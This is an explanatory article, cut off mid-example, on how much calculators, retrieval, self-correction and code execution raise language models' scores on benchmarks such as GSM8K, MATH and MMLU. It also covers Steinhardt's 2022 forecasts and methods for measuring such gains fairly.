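# How much calculators, retrieval and error correction raise language models' benchmark scores

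## What were calculators, retrieval and error correction expected to add, and on which tests?

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A developer can raise that score by training a larger model on more data, which is expensive. Giving an existing model an aid is often much cheaper. The aid can be a calculator for arithmetic, a program that fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents (retrieval), or a procedure for the model to check and revise its own answer (error correction).

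In July 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, spent an hour with his research group estimating how far scores on two well-known benchmarks would rise within a year, and how much of that rise could come from improvements such as calculators, retrieval and error correction. He had co-written the papers that introduced both benchmarks. The group estimated the gains from many of the improvements in percentage points of accuracy (a rise from 50% to 54% is four points), so their estimates can be compared with the results of later experiments.

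### How a language model answers an exam question

A language model computes a probability for every token that might come next in the text it receives. A token is a word or part of a word. To write a longer passage, the model adds one token, computes the probabilities again, and repeats this until it stops.

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model needs to predict only one token. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and the new question followed by the word "Answer". They compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and counted the most likely one as the model's choice. When a question has no options, the model writes out a response, and a program compares the final number or expression with the answer key.

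A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. It gives the model room to work through questions that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that changing only the solved example in the prompt can be enough to produce one. In the first version, the example was about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and it gave only the answer, 11. The model then had to say how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and it wrongly answered 27. In the second version, the example included the steps (two cans of three make six, and 5 + 6 = 11). The model then wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

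Writing out the reasoning before the answer raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), from 17.9% to 56.9% on a benchmark of school word problems. To find out why, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or give the reasoning after the answer. In both cases, scores were about the same as with no reasoning. So extra computation alone does not explain the gain; the steps need content and must come before the answer.

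Written steps also let readers see where a solution goes wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, another Google model, and judged 46% of them almost right, with only minor mistakes such as a calculation error or one missing step. A calculator or a second look might fix those. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence, which a calculator can't fix.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gave another reason to want error correction: a model that writes one token at a time has no built-in way to take back a mistake, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. Developers have since changed the baseline. Reasoning models, which now dominate the field, learn in training to write long chains of thought before they answer, with no worked example in the prompt.

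### The four tests

The school word problems come from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers, with 1,000 set aside for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets. The four batches make 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem, but models in 2021 could not. They also depended heavily on writing out their working. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when it wrote out its solutions, but 5.2% when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to give the answer directly.

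MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. They cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* scoreboard uses only the 1,324 test problems at the hardest level. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different groups of two marbles he can choose. Two yellows make one group, and two different colours out of four make six more, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is trivial, and the only difficulty is seeing that there are two cases.

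For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a few university students 20 MATH problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who does not like mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend with size continued, a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%, too many to build. Having models write out steps lowered their scores on MATH, perhaps partly because the models were small. Wei and colleagues later found that chains of thought also hurt most models under 10 billion parameters.

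The Massive Multitask Language Understanding test (MMLU) is much broader, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, history, marketing, physics and medicine. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100. The answer is 76, but the options include 75, which a careless reader might choose. A medical question describes a man whose blood calcium has fallen after surgery for thyroid cancer, and asks which damaged vessel explains it. Guessing yields 25%. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based partly on strong candidates' scores in the real exams and partly on educated guesswork.

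The two sample questions show why calculators and retrieval looked promising for MMLU. Someone could look up the vessel in a good textbook, while the question with the list of numbers requires counting. Hendrycks and colleagues found that nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects were calculation-heavy scientific or mathematical subjects. The model could recite the rule for the order of operations but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3.

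Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came after the 2022 forecast, but it is now commonly used to measure how much search and code raise scores. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe its 2,500 questions, which came from nearly 1,000 specialists. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, and biology and medicine 11%. About a quarter are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone that hummingbirds have near the tail.

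Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had to write questions that a simple internet search would not answer, so its designers meant retrieval to be of limited use. The designers also tested every question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 reached human reviewers. This selection partly explains low early scores, such as 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

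### The forecasts that had already missed

In August 2021, Steinhardt's group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score that any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt called MATH and MMLU the most notable of the four. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. They did not expect a model to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast.

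By the deadline, the best scores were 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU. DeepMind's Chinchilla model held the MMLU record, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives as 67.6%. That was already above the 63.4% that the 73 forecasters had predicted for June 2023. Both the MATH and MMLU scores were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasters were overconfident as well as wrong in their central estimates.

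The MATH record came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts were due. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva as PaLM trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Minerva wrote out chains of thought and reached 50.3% by majority vote, which means sampling many solutions to each problem and submitting the most common final answer. It had no calculator and could not run code, so several obvious aids were still untried when Steinhardt's group made its forecasts for the following June.

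### What the group expected on MATH

Much of the forecast depended on what Steinhardt called low-hanging fruit, which here means gains available without training a larger model. Researchers have since learned to express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match them. His list for MATH, in his order, began as follows.

| Improvement | Expected gain on MATH |
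|---|---|
| Choosing among sampled solutions better than majority vote does | 8 points easy to imagine, up to 25 |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematical data | about 5 points, by intuition |
| A better-trained base model | probably 4 points |
| Better chain-of-thought prompting | 3 to 5 points easy to imagine, 10 possible |

A larger model came next, with a gain of a couple of points, though it falls outside the definition. Cleaner web data came after that, with small gains.

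Some of these estimates have more evidence behind them than others. The 25-point ceiling for better selection is based on a measurement. The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva produced a correct, properly reasoned solution among 256 attempts for at least 68% of the problems, while majority vote got 43.4% right. A perfect method for choosing among solutions would therefore add about 25 points. Nobody had such a method for competition mathematics, so the estimated gain was only 8 points.

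Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised text. Google had stopped training the largest Minerva after 26 billion tokens, although its mathematical collection held 38.5 billion, so there was some room for further training. New material looked harder to find, because Steinhardt's group estimated that the collection already included most of the mathematics available on the web.

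Steinhardt estimated that a better base model would add 4 points. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that the big models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they learned from. Their model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher, a much larger DeepMind model, with the same training compute by learning from about four times as much text. Steinhardt judged that training PaLM this way would help about as much as making it four times bigger. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters, a factor of 8.7, had raised Minerva's score by 7 points. If every doubling adds the same amount, a factor of four adds 7 × log 4 / log 8.7, or about 4.5 points, close to his 4. This was also the most expensive item on his list because it required a whole new training run, and he was unsure anyone would pay for one.

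The fourth row includes error correction. Steinhardt had in mind both fine-tuning models to write better chains of thought and using follow-up prompts to have the model fix mistakes in its first attempt. He gave no separate number for either refinement.

The ranked list did not include calculators. They came up when the group asked what kinds of mistakes Minerva was still making. The group estimated that calculation errors caused around 30% of the remaining mistakes. Minerva still got 49.7% of the problems wrong, so by that estimate calculation errors lowered its score by about 15 points, and Steinhardt thought they would probably be fairly easy to fix. The nearest published count found a similar share. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had solved and the 8-billion-parameter one had not, and attributed 70 of the smaller model's failures (35%)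 to wrong calculations and 82 to wrong reasoning. But the larger model had solved every problem in that sample. The problems that the largest Minerva still got wrong were harder, and arithmetic errors may have caused a smaller share of those failures.

Fifteen points was generous compared with what calculators had achieved so far. Steinhardt noted that a calculator had raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by about 4 points. Wei and colleagues measured a smaller gain with the same model, from 56.9% to 58.6%. Steinhardt thought there was about an even chance that someone would try a calculator on MATH if at least one industry laboratory published a paper on mathematics that year. He also considered verifiers, which are models or programs that score candidate solutions. One had raised GPT-3's score on GSM8K by about 20 points, but he doubted that an effective one would be easy to make for problems as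 varied as those in MATH.

The easy-to-imagine gains in the table add up to 20 to 22 points. Steinhardt's median forecast was 21 points if a large organisation made a serious attempt, with a one-in-four chance of less than 14 and a one-in-five chance of more than 28. Adding the gains assumes that they don't overlap, which is a strong assumption. For instance, majority vote already removes many random arithmetic errors, because they lead to different wrong answers that are outvoted by the correct one, so a calculator would fix some of the same errors.

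He checked his total of 50.3 plus 21, or about 71%, against the pace of progress. Scores on MATH had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month since March 2021. Another year at that rate would bring the score to 85%, and a year at 60% of that rate would bring it to 71%, the same as his total. His final median was 73%, which he had raised slightly towards the 74% then forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. Forecasters on Hypermind, whose previous forecast had been far too low, predicted 64.1%.

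### What the group expected on MMLU

The list for MMLU was shorter and vaguer, and Steinhardt presented it as the result of a quick brainstorm. Its three entries were external calculators and other methods specific to science and mathematics; improvements in chain of thought, which might also help outside the sciences, especially if they helped with error correction; and retrieval of general knowledge.

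Before pricing any of these, he corrected the starting point. Chinchilla held the overall record, but Minerva was much better at the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that make up its science, technology, engineering and mathematics portion, usually called MMLU-STEM. Minerva scored 75.0% there and Chinchilla 54.9%. A single model with Chinchilla's general knowledge and Minerva's scientific skill would therefore gain

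(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 20.1 × 1/3 = 6.7 points

on the whole test, and reach 74.2%. In that sense, he wrote, MMLU performance was already at 74.2%, though no one model had achieved it. Google owned one of the two and DeepMind the other, and he gave a probability of about 65% that somebody would combine their strengths within the year.

The sum is right, but it compares models that took the test in different ways. Chinchilla picked a letter directly, whereas Minerva's 75.0% came from writing out a chain of thought 16 times per question and taking a majority vote. When Minerva also picked a letter directly, it scored 63.9%, and PaLM, before the extra mathematical training, scored 58.7%. Dividing each gain by three, as Steinhardt did, splits the 6.7 points into 1.3 for starting from PaLM, 1.7 for the mathematical training, and 3.7 for the chain of thought and the voting. More than half of the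 gain therefore came from how the model took the test, and an organisation could have had that part without training anything.

He expected MATH scores to improve over the next year by about half as much as they had with Minerva. He therefore also halved the 6.7 points, and expected science-specific methods, including calculators, to add roughly 3 more points on MMLU. He gave about a 20% chance that significant advances in retrieving general knowledge would arrive within the year and that someone would use them on MMLU, but he didn't estimate how many points they would add.

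That figure is low given what retrieval had already done elsewhere. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, Chinchilla got 35.5% from memory, and Hoffmann and colleagues list 54.4% for the best system that could consult documents. The 19-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two scores come from different models, but it was enough reason to put retrieval on the list. Steinhardt doubted the timing, and he saw nothing about MMLU that would attract special effort. He expected most of its gains to come from general improvements in language models.

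He thought all the easy improvements together would add about 5 points to the 74.2%, for a total of 79.2%. He assigned 3 of those points to science-specific methods, which leaves only about 2 for error correction, retrieval, and chain of thought in the other subjects combined. He never stated that remainder, but it is the closest thing in the forecast to an estimate of the gain from error correction and retrieval.

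Extrapolating the historical trend gave a higher estimate. MMLU scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and at three-quarters of that pace they would rise 10.8 points in a year, from 74.2% to 85%. Steinhardt gave the trend more weight and settled near 83%, then lowered his final median to 82% because he saw an 18% chance that no record-setting new language model would appear. He gave a 25% chance to scores above 89%, about the level of human experts.

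## How can the gain from one added method be measured?

Steinhardt's figure of 15 points for calculation errors was an upper limit, since it was the gain from a fix that repaired every calculation error and left every correct answer unchanged. Real aids do neither. A calculator can't help a model that has set up the wrong sum, and stopping to call one may introduce an error into a solution that would otherwise have been correct.

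### Repaired and spoiled answers

An added method changes a score in only two ways. It turns some wrong answers into right ones, and some right answers into wrong ones. The gain is the difference:

gain = (share of questions wrong × share of those repaired) − (share right × share of those spoiled)

In these terms, Steinhardt's ceiling for Minerva on MATH is 49.7% wrong × 30% arithmetical = 14.9 points. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a calculator repairs 70% of the arithmetical errors and spoils 1% of the right answers. The gain is then

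(49.7 × 0.30 × 0.70) − (50.3 × 0.01) = 10.4 − 0.5 = 9.9 points.

The same calculator would raise a stronger model's score by much less. If a model already scores 90%, and arithmetic still causes 30% of its errors, the calculator would add 2.1 points by fixing errors and lose 0.9 by introducing new ones, for a net gain of 1.2 points. If the model already scored above about 95.5%, the calculator would lower its score. An aid can therefore stop helping because the model has improved, even if the aid works as well as before.

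Self-correction, in which a model checks and revises its own answer, shows how much the second half of the equation matters. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied it with an equivalent formula. GPT-4 Turbo started at 84.3% on MMLU and corrected almost half (49.6%) of its wrong answers, which added 7.8 points. But it also changed 11.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because it had more than five times as many right answers as wrong ones, this took away 9.8 points, and the score fell to 82.3%. Qwen-Max, a model from Alibaba, corrected only 11.6% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 0.8% of its right ones, so its score rose from 83.8% to 85.0%.

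### Why points mislead near the top of the scale

A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors. A rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them, although both are gains of five points. Relative error reduction corrects for this by dividing the drop in the error rate by the original error rate:

relative error reduction = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) tested models of several sizes on MMLU, with and without retrieval. Retrieval raised the smallest model's score from 48.7% to 60.6%, a gain of 11.9 points, and the largest model's from 76.3% to 81.9%, a gain of 5.5 points (the gains are calculated from unrounded scores). The largest model gained less than half as many points as the smallest, but retrieval removed 23% of the errors in both cases.

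This measure has its own weakness: it treats every error as fixable, but some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong. Fang and colleagues take 94.07% as the highest achievable score. If only the errors below that limit count, retrieval removed 26% of them for the smallest model and 31% for the largest, so retrieval seems to become more useful as models grow. The result depends more on the exact limit chosen as a model's score approaches it.

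### Compute-equivalent gain

Neither measure allows a fair comparison between benchmarks. Five points on MATH may be much harder to gain than five points on MMLU, and the same goes for a fifth of the errors. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. Their calculation has four steps:

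1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the method. The training should be efficient, so that C is the least compute that achieves p.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the method.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

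Step 3 is the hard one, because few people can afford to train a whole series of models. Davidson and colleagues mostly searched published results for a small model that used the method and beat a larger model that did not. For example, a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters solved more school word problems with a verifier than the 175-billion-parameter version did without one. By their estimate the larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier was worth at least that much. These are some of their estimates:

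| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to use a web browser | over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | about 0.01% | 1 |
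| Memory retrieval, which looks up similar text while the model writes | over 43 on one next-word-prediction dataset | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Verification | over 26 on school word problems | about 0.05% | 200 |

All five methods took far fewer resources to set up than a new training run. Verification took a lot of computation to use, because the model had to write 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier had to rate them all. That is a major drawback for a company that answers millions of questions, though it hardly matters to a researcher who wants to show once that a model can solve a problem.

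Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they say they don't have high confidence in any individual estimate. Many of the figures are lower bounds. The gains are also domain-specific. Toolformer gained little in translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. The figure of 43 for memory retrieval comes from a dataset of Wikipedia text, and two of the other three datasets showed almost no improvement. The WebGPT figure is an even weaker measure of what a browser adds, because it compares models that learned from different numbers of browsing demonstrations and so mostly measures the value of more demonstrations.

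A bigger problem is that C′ depends on how well extra training would have worked. A badly trained larger model is easy to beat, which makes any method that beats it look good. The chain-of-thought figure came from PaLM, which was trained on too little text for its size. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models that were probably better trained, on tests that were mostly less mathematical, and got 1.2 for MMLU. On another benchmark, AQuA, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the estimate was 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought did harm. The calculation failed because, without chain of thought, the larger model happened to score lower than the smaller one.

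At the other extreme, their fitted trend for PaLM on MATH gave a factor of 1,200,000 for Minerva's extra training and majority vote together. They thought some of these fitted estimates were implausibly high. The table is a rough guide to which methods were worth having in 2023 but shouldn't be used to rank them.

### Experiments since 2025

Davidson and colleagues recommended controlled experiments, and Fang and colleagues have since run one for retrieval. They trained five models on the same collection of text and let each model retrieve passages from it while answering MMLU questions. They fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much compute a model without retrieval would need to match each score with retrieval.

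| Parameters | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points | Errors removed | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 23% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 | 23% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 23% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 23% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 | 23% | 2.9 |

The last three columns describe the same ten scores in different ways. As models get larger, the gain in points falls steadily, the share of errors removed hardly changes, and the compute-equivalent gain rises before it falls. The share of errors removed shows how many of a model's remaining mistakes retrieval can fix. The compute-equivalent gain is more useful for choosing between retrieval and a bigger training run, and by that measure retrieval's advantage eventually shrank. The final compute-equivalent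 gain of 2.9 is the least certain, because calculating it meant extending the curve well beyond the largest model trained.

Compute-equivalent gains don't always fall with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied changes to the design and training of small language models. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They also found that gains can overlap: multiplying the separate gains from several improvements predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but together the improvements delivered a 7.9-fold gain. So a factor measured for one method at one scale is a poor guide to what that method will add to a much larger model that already has other aids.

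### What else changed?

A before-and-after comparison measures everything that changed between the two scores, and the method of interest is often only part of that.

A model given an added method has often also had extra fine-tuning, which can account for part of its gain. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model learned from programming solutions written by a larger one. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it learned from unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when a program had first run the solutions and discarded the ones that failed. Of the 30.7-point gain, 14 points therefore came from the extra training alone and 16.7 from checking the code. To isolate the effect of an aid, researchers need to give the model without it the same fine-tuning.

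Many methods also use more compute while the model answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10 from early reasoning models on three science and mathematics benchmarks, with wide uncertainty. However, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking on. For the Claude models, Epoch AI attributed the gain about equally to the new training and to the longer thinking. A fairer baseline would use the extra compute simply, such as by taking a majority vote. In Fang and colleagues' tests, a majority vote alone raised a small Llama model from 71.6% to 75.3% on MMLU. A more elaborate method that uses as much compute should have to beat 75.3%.

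Changes in the prompt can matter just as much, and a difference of one sentence could easily lead two papers to opposite conclusions about self-correction. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts asking the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reconsider its answers to GSM8K problems. When the prompt repeated the question, the model corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.3% of its right ones. When the prompt encouraged it to look for mistakes, it corrected 47.9% and spoiled 22.3%. The model's initial score was 71.0%, so by the equation above the first prompt gained 7.1 points and the second lost 1.9.

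Finally, a method can change how many answers the grading program is able to read. The program has to find the final answer in the model's text and usually marks the answer wrong if it can't. A method that gives the model a second attempt also gives the program a second chance to find an answer. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated this effect from real changes of answer in tests of self-correction. In 12 combinations of model and benchmark where the program had failed to read at least 5% of the first answers, changes in readability generally affected scores more than changes from one readable answer to another. In a smaller test with two very large models, revision raised scores by up to 27.5 points, but questions whose first and revised answers were both readable contributed no net gain in any of the five comparisons. Different prompts could also turn an apparent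 gain into an apparent loss. Chen and colleagues tested only self-correction, but any method that changes the length or layout of a response could cause the same problem.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly fair comparison involves some luck, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions:

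standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 60% on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,500), or about 1 point. A score of 90% on a 49-question test has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 49), or about 4 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, which is about 2 points for the first score and 8 for the second, though the formula is rough for so few questions. Each question on the smaller test is worth about 2 points, so a method that corrects two answers and spoils none raises the score by about 4 points. A method that was equally likely to correct or spoil each answer it changed would produce the same gain from two changes a quarter of the time.

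The difference between two scores from separate sets of questions is less certain than either score alone, because luck affects both. Two scores near 60%, each from a different set of 2,500 questions, would have to differ by about 2.7 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A paired comparison is more precise because it uses the same questions for both scores and measures the change on each one. An easy set of questions raises both scores, so most of that luck cancels out, and only the answers that the added method repaired or spoiled contribute to the error.

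Comparing the two sets of answers question by question measures the gain more precisely. The imaginary calculator for Minerva corrects the answers to 10.4% of all questions and spoils 0.5%. On MATH's 5,000 test problems, counting these changes gives the gain a standard error of about 0.45 points, compared with about 1 point if the pairing is ignored. Readers can't get this precision from reports that give only the two overall scores, because they can't tell which answers changed.

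Scores also vary by chance because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that it is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions when the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if each gets one run and the comparison is unpaired. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces the required difference to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

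Most of the gains that Steinhardt's group expected were between 3 and 8 points, so many small benchmarks could not have detected them reliably. Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, even with pairing and under fairly favourable assumptions. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics in several languages, are not independent, because they are translations of 250 problems. Allowing for that raised the standard error in Miller's example from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Published error bars may often be too narrow for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that is right, a reported standard error of 1 point should be between 1.7 and 2.5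 points.

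## How much do calculators and code execution add?

A plain calculator usually added only two or three points to models' scores on school word problems in 2022, because few of their wrong answers were purely arithmetic errors. Code execution, in which a model writes a program, runs it and reads the output, added much more because a program can also solve equations and search through cases. By July 2026, code added almost nothing to a leading model's score on research mathematics, but it still raised the same model's score on a chart-reading test from 30% to 83%.

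### Calculators that insert the result

The training solutions in GSM8K contain instructions for a calculator. Cobbe and colleagues annotated each calculation by repeating it and its result inside double angle brackets. For example, where a solution calculates that Beth bakes 4 × 2 dozen cookies, the annotation is <<4*2=8>>. A model trained on thousands of these solutions learns to write the annotations itself. During a test, once the model has written the opening brackets, an expression and an equals sign, the software evaluates the expression and inserts the result in place of the number the model would have written. The model then continues from the correct value.

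A model with a calculator still has to choose the numbers, the operations and the order of the steps. Cobbe and colleagues gave a calculator to every model they trained because arithmetic mistakes were common. All their scores include its help, so they don't show how much it added.

Wei and colleagues did measure the difference. They let each model finish its chain of thought, then used a Python program to recalculate every equation in it. The program carried each new result into the later equations by matching the text. These are the scores on GSM8K, with the last two columns calculated from them:

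| Model | Chain of thought | With calculator | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.4% | 6.9% | 2.5 | 3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 14.3% | 17.8% | 3.5 | 4% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 46.9% | 49.6% | 2.7 | 5% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.9% | 58.6% | 1.7 | 4% |
| Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code | 63.1% | 65.4% | 2.3 | 6% |

The gain for PaLM is less than half of the 4 points Steinhardt had quoted. The calculator never removed more than about 6% of a model's errors, whereas his group had estimated that arithmetic caused around 30% of Minerva's remaining mistakes on MATH. Both figures could be right because the tests differ, but they suggest that 30% was a generous estimate of what a simple calculator could fix.

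The wrong solutions show why the gain was so small. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. The model had misunderstood the question in 20 and left out a step in 18. The other 7 included invented facts, repetitive text and mixed-up symbols, and none of the categories was arithmetic. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into pieces 6 inches long, and the model multiplied 4 by 6 to get 24 pieces. A calculator would not have fixed this, because 4 × 6 is 24. The correct solution is to convert the 4 feet to 48 inches and divide by 6, which gives 8 pieces.

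Calculators helped more when the problems were easy to set up and the model was bad at arithmetic. On MAWPS, where many problems take only one or two steps, UL2's score rose from 19.1% to 42.7% and LaMDA's from 57.9% to 69.3%. PaLM already scored 93.3% there and gained 0.2 points. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the calculator changed no model's score. On ASDiv, another problem set, it lowered the three strongest models' scores by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

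### Teaching a model when to call a calculator

GSM8K's annotations depend on solutions that people wrote. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a model to call tools with only a handful of human examples for each tool. They started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web text. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model a few examples of text with tool calls in it, and have it insert possible calls into the web text.
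2. Run every call and record the result.
3. Keep a call only if its result makes the words that follow easier to predict.
4. Train the model further on the same text, with the remaining calls in place.

The third step needs no human judge, because a language model already assigns a probability to every next token. Its loss is high when it gave the actual next tokens low probabilities. Let L⁺ be the loss on the tokens after the call when the model can see both the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss without the call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The procedure keeps the call if

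L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that Schick and colleagues set for each tool. Only the next five tokens count, and the nearest count most, so a call has to appear just before the place where its result is useful.

For example, one sentence reports that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator call for 400/1400 returns 0.29, and placing it just before "29%" makes that figure easy to predict. In another text, the model divided 85 patients by 23, although the 23 was a percentage. The result, 3.70, did not help predict the next words, so the call scored slightly below zero. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

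After this training, the model, now called Toolformer, can write the name of a tool, an input and an arrow. The software pauses the model at the arrow, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. Schick and colleagues tested it on three sets of word problems, with tool calls switched on and off:

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer, calls on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
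| ASDiv | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| SVAMP | 5.2% | 6.3% | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| MAWPS | 9.9% | 15.0% | 44.0% | 19.8% |

Toolformer beat GPT-J by 32.9 points on ASDiv. It still led by 7.3 points with its calculator calls switched off, and that gain came from the extra training, perhaps because the model had seen many worked calculations. The calculator added the other 25.6 points. Toolformer used it for 97.9% of the problems, partly because Schick and colleagues let the model start a call whenever the token that begins one was among its ten most likely next tokens.

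These gains are about ten times the size of those on GSM8K, but the starting scores were very low. Toolformer was given no worked examples in its prompt and did not write out its reasoning. When Wei and colleagues prompted a later version of GPT-3 to write a chain of thought, it scored 71.3% on ASDiv, and adding a calculator did not help. Toolformer also could make only one tool call per problem and had not learned to use one result in the next calculation, which most GSM8K problems would require. Schick and colleagues also tested smaller models and found that those below about 775 million parameters gained little from most of the tools, so a model needs some capability to use even a calculator.

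### Handing over the whole computation

A calculator evaluates one expression at a time, and the model has to know which expression to write. A program can do more. For example, a typical competition problem is to find the smallest positive integer that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, 5 when divided by 9, and 7 when divided by 11.

The quick solution depends on noticing that each remainder is 4 less than the divisor. If the unknown number is n, then n + 4 is divisible by 7, 9 and 11. The smallest positive number divisible by all three is 7 × 9 × 11 = 693, so n = 689. A calculator helps little with this solution because the hard part is noticing the pattern.

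With code, the model can skip the insight and translate the question directly:

```
n = 1
while not (n % 7 == 3 and n % 9 == 5 and n % 11 == 7):
    n = n + 1
print(n)
```

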